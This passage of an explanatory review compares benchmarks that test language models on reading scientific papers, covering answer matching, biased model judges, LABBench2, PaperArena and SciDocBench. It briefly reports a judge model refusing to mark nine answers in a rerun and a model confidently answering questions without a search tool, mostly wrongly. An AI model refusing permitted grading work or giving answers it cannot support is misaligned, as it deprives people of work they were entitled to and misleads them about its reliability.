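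With true sentences, a model that already knows what brandade is doesn't need the sentence about the food. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the sentence about the character in 64.6% of cases but the one about the food in only 21.4%, which would make sense if it was relying on its own knowledge of the food. GPT-5 cited both sentences more than 95% of the time.

False sentences remove that shortcut. The accuracy of GLM-5.2, an open model, fell only from 79% to 72%, so it mostly followed the text. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 28% to 8%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash also kept high accuracy, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the two Claude Sonnet models lost more. The comparison is imperfect because the two versions involve different foods as well as different facts.

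A model can understand the text in such a test and still answer wrongly. A careful person who reads that falafel contains lamb may suspect a mistake. The prompt told models to use only the text, which makes the expected answer clear, but accepting a falsehood on instruction is a separate skill from reading. Experimental results are better material for these tests than common knowledge. Nobody knows in advance whether an unfamiliar classifier will score 74% or 86%, so a changed figure need not look like an error.

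Altering a paper takes more care than altering a single sentence, because the same result may appear in the abstract, a table, a graph and the conclusion. If the abstract still reports the old value, a model that gives the old answer may have read the paper correctly. Someone also has to work out the new correct answer and check it as thoroughly as the original.

### Does the result carry over?

A benchmark score is of little use if it holds only for that benchmark's questions, even if the model understood every paper in it. Several results suggest that success on one reading task does not guarantee success on another.

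In *LongBench Pro*, models averaged more than 80 points at locating information in long documents, but 57.7 at combining information scattered across them. They averaged less than 55 on answering questions and on writing summaries. A benchmark of table lookups could therefore give a misleading impression of how well a model summarises the same papers.

Readers also ask questions that a paper does not answer. Banerjee and colleagues mixed each of QASPER's papers with ten others and included some of these questions. GPT-5 scored 0.605 out of 1 on the 38 questions that had an answer and 0.083 on the 12 that did not. GLM-5.2, tested on 200 questions, scored 0.735 on those with an answer and 0.5 on those without. The other papers may have contributed to the lower scores on unanswerable questions, because they could contain a plausible answer to a general question such as which datasets were used.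 ELAIPBench cannot test for this weakness because every item has at least one correct option.

The sample of papers matters as well. ELAIPBench has about three questions per paper. If a model misunderstands a paper's central idea, it may get all three questions wrong. Statisticians allow for this by estimating how many independent questions a test is worth:

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where n is the number of questions, m is the average number per paper and ρ is the correlation between results on questions about the same paper. If ρ were 0.2, the 403 questions would be worth about 290 independent ones. The margin of error on a score of 40% would grow from about 4.8 points to 5.6. This covers only the uncertainty about other AI papers of the same kind. No calculation can extend the score to chemistry papers, or to papers whose main results are in graphs, because ELAIPBench contains no such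 material.

### Cues that raise scores and flaws that lower them

Most of the failures described so far make a model look better than it is, but other problems make it look worse and need different checks.

| Problem | Usual effect on the score | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The model remembers the paper or the answer | Raises it | Remove the paper, or use papers newer than the training data |
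| The options hint at the answer | Raises it | Show only the options |
| The correct option copies the paper's wording | Raises it | Run a program that matches words |
| The model prefers certain letters | Raises or lowers it | Change the order of the options |
| The answer key is wrong | Lowers it | Have several specialists answer independently |
| The question has two defensible answers | Lowers it | Ask the specialists to judge every option |
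| The model runs out of space before answering | Lowers it | Count unfinished answers |
| Converting the PDF scrambles a table | Lowers it | Compare the text with the original page |

Wrong answer keys lower scores and hints in the options raise them, so models with very different levels of understanding can get similar scores on different benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks each have 100 multi-answer questions, on which a guess succeeds 10% of the time. In the first, 30 answer keys are wrong. A model that understands 70% of the material answers 49 of the other 70 questions correctly, guesses another 2 and never matches a wrong key, so it scores 51%. In the second, every key is correct, but hints in the options reveal 20 answers. A model that understands only 38% of the material gets those 20, about 30 of the other 80, and perhaps 5 more by guessing, so it scores 55%, higher than the first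 model.

A low score therefore needs explaining as much as a high one does. Testing models with only the answer choices, or without the paper, could not show whether wrong answer keys account for the low scores on ELAIPBench, because those controls only detect inflated scores.

### A protocol for one item

The classifier item shows how the checks fit together. Its correct answer is B, which blames wrong labels. First, three specialists answer it from the full paper without seeing the key. If they do not agree on B, the item needs repair before any model sees it. The model then answers the same item under these conditions, several times each and with the options in different orders:

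| What the model receives | Answer expected from a model that understands the paper | What a different result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The original paper | B | If the answer changes with the order of the options, position bias; otherwise, see the next row |
| Only the results and the footnote | B | If it succeeds here but not with the full paper, it has trouble finding the evidence; if it fails both times, it has trouble with the inference |
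| The question and options, without the paper | No reliable preference for B; perhaps A, since more data usually helps | If it chooses B, it remembers the paper or has picked up a hint |
| Only the options | No reliable preference for B | If it chooses B, the options are giving the answer away |
| The original paper and a reworded question | B | If it changes its answer, it depends on the wording |
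| The original paper, with a request for evidence | B, citing the fall to 74% and the recovery to 83% | If it cites only unrelated lines, it may have guessed |
| A paper with a different name for the photo collection | B | If it changes its answer, irrelevant details are affecting it |
| A paper in which accuracy rises from 81% to 86% because the added photographs are more varied | A | If it still chooses B, it is relying on memory or on the options |
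| A paper in which the second run stopped early, relabelling made no difference and a full-length run reached 83% | D | If it still chooses B, it has not followed the reasoning from the results to the cause |

The two papers with changed results are the hardest part to prepare but also the most informative. Together with the original, they give the same question three different correct answers (B, A and D). If the options stay in the same order, a model that remembers the published answer, always picks the same letter or follows a hint in the options can be right on at most one of the three papers. Random guessing has a 1 in 64 chance of getting all three right.

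Dai and colleagues could run the no-paper and choices-only tests on all 403 ELAIPBench questions at a small fraction of the cost of the original test, because these runs require no new writing and very little input text. They could use the altered papers for only a random sample of perhaps 50 questions, after specialists had checked the answer keys.

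## Tests that use written answers, search and tools

Someone who asks a chatbot about a paper rarely supplies four possible answers and may not know which paper to consult. Some benchmarks come closer to ordinary use by leaving out the options, making the model find the paper, or giving it software tools. Each change tests something that ELAIPBench does not, but also introduces new sources of error in the scores.

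### Answer matching

Without multiple-choice options, a model has to produce an answer instead of recognising one. In answer matching, a second language model marks the written answer by deciding whether it means the same as a reference answer. This is usually easier than judging the answer without a reference, because the second model does not have to solve the question itself.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, tested the method on MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can check by fixed rules. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote an answer to each problem. The researchers then compared the program's verdict on each problem with the verdicts from other tests. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which has the same formula as Cohen's kappa but estimates chance agreement from the two sets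 of verdicts pooled together.

| Test | Agreement with the program (π) |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| The model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 marks the written answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B compares the written answer with the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 compares the written answer with the reference | 0.98 |

Most of the disagreement under multiple choice came from problems that Qwen2.5-7B could solve with the options but not without them. Judging each option separately gave an average of about 50%, close to the correct 52%. But with accuracy near 50%, a π of 0.43 means that the two tests disagreed on more than a quarter of the problems. Chandak and colleagues regard questions with several correct options as much the same task as judging each option separately, so a score on ELAIPBench's multi-answer questions may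 be a poor guide to which questions a model could answer in its own words.

For subjects where no program can check the answers, people graded written responses to questions from GPQA's hardest set and from MMLU-Pro, a ten-option successor to MMLU. Small models that graded with a reference answer agreed with the human graders almost as well as the humans agreed with each other. The strongest models did worse when they graded without one, and more than 80% of their errors were wrong answers they accepted. Removing the answer options lowered scores on the GPQA questions by more than 20 points, to 60% for the best models, and changed the ranking of several models.

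The method costs no more than multiple choice, even with the extra model, because models write less when they have no options to check.

Answer matching suits fewer questions than multiple choice. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that had a single correct answer and were specific enough to answer without options, which removed more than half of them. They did not test whether a model could earn credit by giving vague answers or listing several possibilities. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that readers would be suspicious of a model that scored unusually high only on written answers. Answer matching also does not correct errors in the answer key, such as the one the Astute RAG question seems to have.

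### Errors made by model judges

A model judge can agree with people on most answers and still be biased in one direction. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test on legal statutes, a model judge and human markers agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. The judge rejected another 10.8% that people had accepted, and accepted only 0.9% that people had rejected. As a result, GPT-4o scored 62.1% with the judge and 72.0% with the human markers. Some of the answers the judge rejected were consistent with the reference but less specific.

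Answers that differ from the reference are the hardest to mark. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) used two model judges to mark answers to riddles from many communities. Each judge rejected about 5% of the answers that people had labelled correct, but 25% to 29% of those that were valid but different from the expected solution. Both judges also accepted too many wrong answers from the strongest models. Together they accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected, and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5.

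Adding a second judge has limited benefit because the two judges shared about two thirds of their errors. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) makes the same point about short factual answers. If the reference omits a correct answer, every judge that relies on it may reject that answer, and averaging their verdicts won't help. Disagreement between judges still helps identify doubtful cases. In one part of the riddle experiment, human markers disagreed with one another on 27% of the answers that divided the judges, compared with about 3% of the others.

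A judge can give the same verdict every time and still be unreliable. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compares two small judge models with nine people who marked the same 300 responses. The people's marks had an average correlation of 0.967, so any large difference between their marks and a judge's is more likely to come from the judge's error than from human inconsistency.

Unlike a riddle test, a research-paper benchmark can give the judge the relevant part of the paper, so the judge could accept a correct answer that the reference leaves out.

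### From LAB-Bench to LABBench2

LAB-Bench, the collection of biology tests that includes LitQA2, used multiple choice throughout. In its paper on the successor, LABBench2, Edison Scientific calls this a concession that made grading easier. LABBench2 has more than 1,900 tasks and no multiple-choice questions. A language model marks most of the written answers, while programs check the results of tasks such as designing DNA sequences.

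LitQA3 replaces LitQA2 and has 168 questions. Most are new, and the rest are LitQA2 questions, reworded where necessary to make sense without multiple-choice options. Biologists who had doctorates or were studying for them wrote the questions, and each one went through several rounds of review. As in LitQA2, the model has to find a particular paper and read beyond its abstract.

Written answers also allow questions that would be hard to ask as multiple choice. In SourceQuality, another part of LABBench2, the model has to explain why a panel of experts excluded a study from a systematic review, a survey that combines the evidence on a medical question. A list of four reasons would reveal what to look for, so the model has to find the study's most important weakness without one. Gemini 3 Pro has the best score, 90.0%.

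#### Why scores fell

Models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on LABBench2 than on the corresponding parts of LAB-Bench. The missing options are only one possible reason, because several other things changed at the same time:

- Most LitQA3 questions are new, as are all the questions about figures and tables.
- In the standard version of the figure and table questions, the model has to find the paper, whereas LAB-Bench supplied an image.
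- Questions about databases cover more sources and more obscure entries.
- Laboratory protocols are longer, and cloning tasks require a complete design instead of an answer about one step.
- A model or a program now checks the content of an answer, whereas LAB-Bench only needed a letter.

The lack of answer options could still account for much of the fall in scores. A model that can write correct answers to half of the questions would gain 12.5 points by guessing among four options on the rest. Scores on GPQA fell by over 20 points when the same questions were asked without options.

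Search could have an equally large effect, since GPT-5.2 lost about 22 points on LABBench2's figure questions when it had to find the paper itself. A judge as strict as the one in *Beyond Case Law* would lower scores by 10 points. These figures come from different tests and can't be added, but each of the three causes has a large enough effect to matter.

Researchers could measure the effect of the answer format with the LitQA2 questions that Edison Scientific reused. They could give the same model each question with and without options, using the same search tools both times. They would also need to mark the letters and the written answers equally carefully. Even when marking the original multiple-choice LitQA2 results, Skarlinski and colleagues used GPT-4 to extract the chosen letter from PaperQA2's response.

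#### The latest LitQA3 scores

GPT-5.2 Pro leads Edison Scientific's LitQA3 leaderboard with 85.1% (143 of 168 questions). The leaderboard covers five models, all released by February 2026, so it is a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. *Introducing PaperQA3* (White, Braza and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer version of Edison Scientific's own search system. At its high-effort setting, that system scored above GPT-5.2 Pro across a group of LABBench2 tests that includes LitQA3. The results appear in a chart without exact figures.

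In a June 2026 rerun of Edison Scientific's test, listed in the public collection Inspect Evals, GPT-5.2 with tools scored 79.9%, close to the 81.5% in the original report. However, the model that marked the answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused to mark nine of them, a problem that a multiple-choice test would not have. The rerun left those nine out, so its score corresponds to 127 correct answers out of 159. Depending on how many of the nine were correct, the score on all 168 questions would be between 75.6% and 81.0%.

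### What search adds to the test

A search test measures whether a system can recognise the right source among many, which matters to anyone who doesn't already have the paper. But the result also depends on what the system can search. *AstaBench* (2025) used LitQA2 to test how well systems find papers. For 114 of the 199 questions it used, its index held only the abstract of the relevant paper, even though LitQA2's answers are in the body. It based its main results on the other 85 questions. Including the 114 would have made gaps in the index look like weaknesses in the search system.

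Besides the risk that a test's answers are online, White and colleagues point out that scores can depend more on how reliably a search tool works than on how well the model reasons. They tried to reduce this problem by retrying failed searches and using papers that anyone can access.

When a search fails, a model may answer anyway. In the *EMBL AI Librarian* experiment, GPT-5.4 attempted every LitQA2 question even without a search tool, and most of its answers were wrong. A benchmark that records only accuracy gives these wrong answers the same score as an admission that the source was unavailable.

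Tools can also change which model comes first. On Edison Scientific's leaderboard for LABBench2, Gemini 3 Pro leads GPT-5.2 without tools, with an average score across the benchmark's parts of 40.4% to 34.5%. With tools such as web search and code execution, GPT-5.2 leads 60.9% to 56.4%. The runs with tools also used a high reasoning setting and covered one test fewer, so the tools may not explain the whole gain.

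### PaperArena

*PaperArena* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can combine several tools and papers. The model starts with a question and one paper as a PDF. It can search the web, follow citations, convert PDFs, analyse figures, run code and query a database of conference papers. One sample question requires the model to find a baseline result in a cited paper and calculate the percentage improvement. Another is about the growth of a topic at a conference and requires a database query but no close reading.

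The researchers chose 100 papers from a collection of 14,435 on artificial intelligence, half to represent common kinds of research and half from less typical areas. Three language models drafted 2,875 questions, and experts with doctorates discarded the trivial ones, removed obvious hints and rewrote the rest. The experts labelled each of the final 784 questions as easy, medium or hard and recorded the shortest sequence of tools that would solve it.

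The best result was 38.78%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro in a system where one model plans the work and delegates it to others. Three doctoral students scored 83.5% on a subset of 200 questions, with access to Google and GPT-4o. The subset has nearly the same mixture of difficulty levels as the full benchmark, so the difference in questions is unlikely to explain the gap. The published percentages also allow a comparison by format:

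| Format | Questions | Share labelled hard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Doctoral students (200 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 126 | 21% | 46.0% | 82.4% |
| Short written answer | 373 | 22% | 44.0% | 83.0% |
| Open written answer | 285 | 49% | 28.8% | 84.7% |

Gemini scored 17 points lower on open answers than on multiple choice, but the open questions include many more hard ones. If both formats had the same mix of difficulty levels as the whole benchmark, the gap would shrink to about 7 points. On easy questions, Gemini did slightly better with open answers. The remaining gap comes mostly from hard questions, of which only 27 are multiple choice, so it could be partly due to chance. The students did about equally well in all three formats.

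PaperArena's score also reflects how well a model plans. When Wang and colleagues gave a single model the shortest sequence of tools in advance, it outperformed both the single-model and the multi-model systems that had to plan for themselves. Gemini, working alone, searched the web more than twice as often, and ran code more than five times as often, as necessary. A wrong answer may come from a poor plan or a badly formed command even if the model understood everything it read. Tool faults, such as a lost database connection, accounted for less than 15% of the observed failures.

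GPT-4o marked the answers, and its verdicts on Gemini's answers to the 200-question subset matched human verdicts 98.5% of the time. These answers may be easier to mark than typical written answers, because 128 of the 200 questions are multiple choice or have a short answer.

### SciDocBench

*SciDocBench* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can produce the structured answers researchers often need, such as a table of results from several papers or a list of errors. It has 124 questions on 116 papers from five scientific fields. The tasks include locating evidence, checking tables for consistency, comparing papers and matching a paper to its code. The model receives all the material it needs, so it does not have to search.

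Experts wrote the questions, and a second person checked each one. Four strong models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then tried each question once. The researchers removed a question only if all four models answered it perfectly. If all four failed, a person had to confirm that the evidence was sufficient and the reference answer was sound. ELAIPBench had no such check for questions that every model failed.

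Each of the 124 questions comes in English and Chinese, and with the documents either as page images or as extracted text with the figures in place, which makes 496 tests. Fixed rules mark 57 of the questions, a language model marks 66, and a program runs the output of the last one. Answers can receive partial credit.

Claude Opus 5 scored highest of 13 models in September 2026, with 62.6 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 61.0 and Gemini 3.6 Flash with 59.9. The gap between the top two is about two questions, too small to show which model is better. The leaderboard has no human score, so it is unclear how 62.6 compares with a specialist's score.

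Some of Claude Opus 5's mistakes would be hard to detect with multiple choice. Asked for the metrics in one section of a paper, it listed all four but added two from elsewhere. In a table with planted errors, it found two and missed another. If the questions had been multiple choice, the model would have had to recognise the complete list but not decide for itself when the list was complete.

The document's format also affected scores. Kimi K2.5 scored 9.0 points higher with page images than with extracted text, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored 7.0 points higher with extracted text. A benchmark that used only one format would partly measure how well each model handles that format.

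Unfinished answers also lower scores. Wu and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, on similar tasks, which raised its score from 40.0 to 45.3. The number of tests on which it gave a final answer within the output limit rose from 323 to 461. A missing answer scores zero, so its average on the tests it finished fell from about 61 to 49. The newly finished tests may have been harder, so the drop doesn't show that the model became worse at reading. The higher overall score came from finishing more often, with no sign that the answers themselves had improved.

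To check the model judge, a human expert marked 100 responses without knowing which model had written them. The expert and the judge both labelled responses as incorrect, partly correct or correct, and they agreed on 92% of them.

### The main benchmarks compared

The scores in the last column use different scales, so they do not rank the benchmarks by difficulty. They also come from models released at different times. For example, PaperArena's best score comes from a model released in 2025, while SciDocBench includes models from summer 2026.

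| Benchmark | Source of questions | Format | Text supplied | Difficulty rule | Controls run | Best score, model and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELAIPBench | Researchers, on papers they knew | Multiple choice, one to three correct options | Whole paper | Result and speed of one verifier, after three models failed | Added passages and web pages; no test without the paper | 43.7%, GPT-5 with an enforced workflow, 2026 |
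| LongBench v2 | Paid annotators | Multiple choice, one correct option | Long documents of many kinds | Results of three models and one reviewer | No document; retrieved passages only | 72.6%, GPT-5.6 Sol with selective reading, 2026 |
| RPC-Bench | Reviewers' comments and authors' replies | Written answers; true or false | Whole paper | None | Page images instead of text | 68.2 out of 100 for correctness and completeness, GPT-5, 2026 |
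| SCALAR | Citations in published papers | Choice of four papers | Citing passage and text of the four papers | Set by the design of the question | Titles and abstracts removed; papers from different years | 92% on the hard level, GPT-5, 2026 |
| LitQA3 | Biologists | Written answers | None; the model searches | None | No tools | 85.1%, GPT-5.2 Pro, leaderboard of August 2026 |
| PaperArena | Drafts by language models, rewritten by experts | Multiple choice, short and open answers | One paper, with tools to find others | Experts' judgment | Shortest sequence of tools supplied | 38.8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro, February 2026 |
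| SciDocBench | Experts | Lists, tables, code and other structured answers | All the papers needed | Removed if four models all answered perfectly | Two languages and two document formats | 62.6 out of 100, Claude Opus 5, September 2026 |
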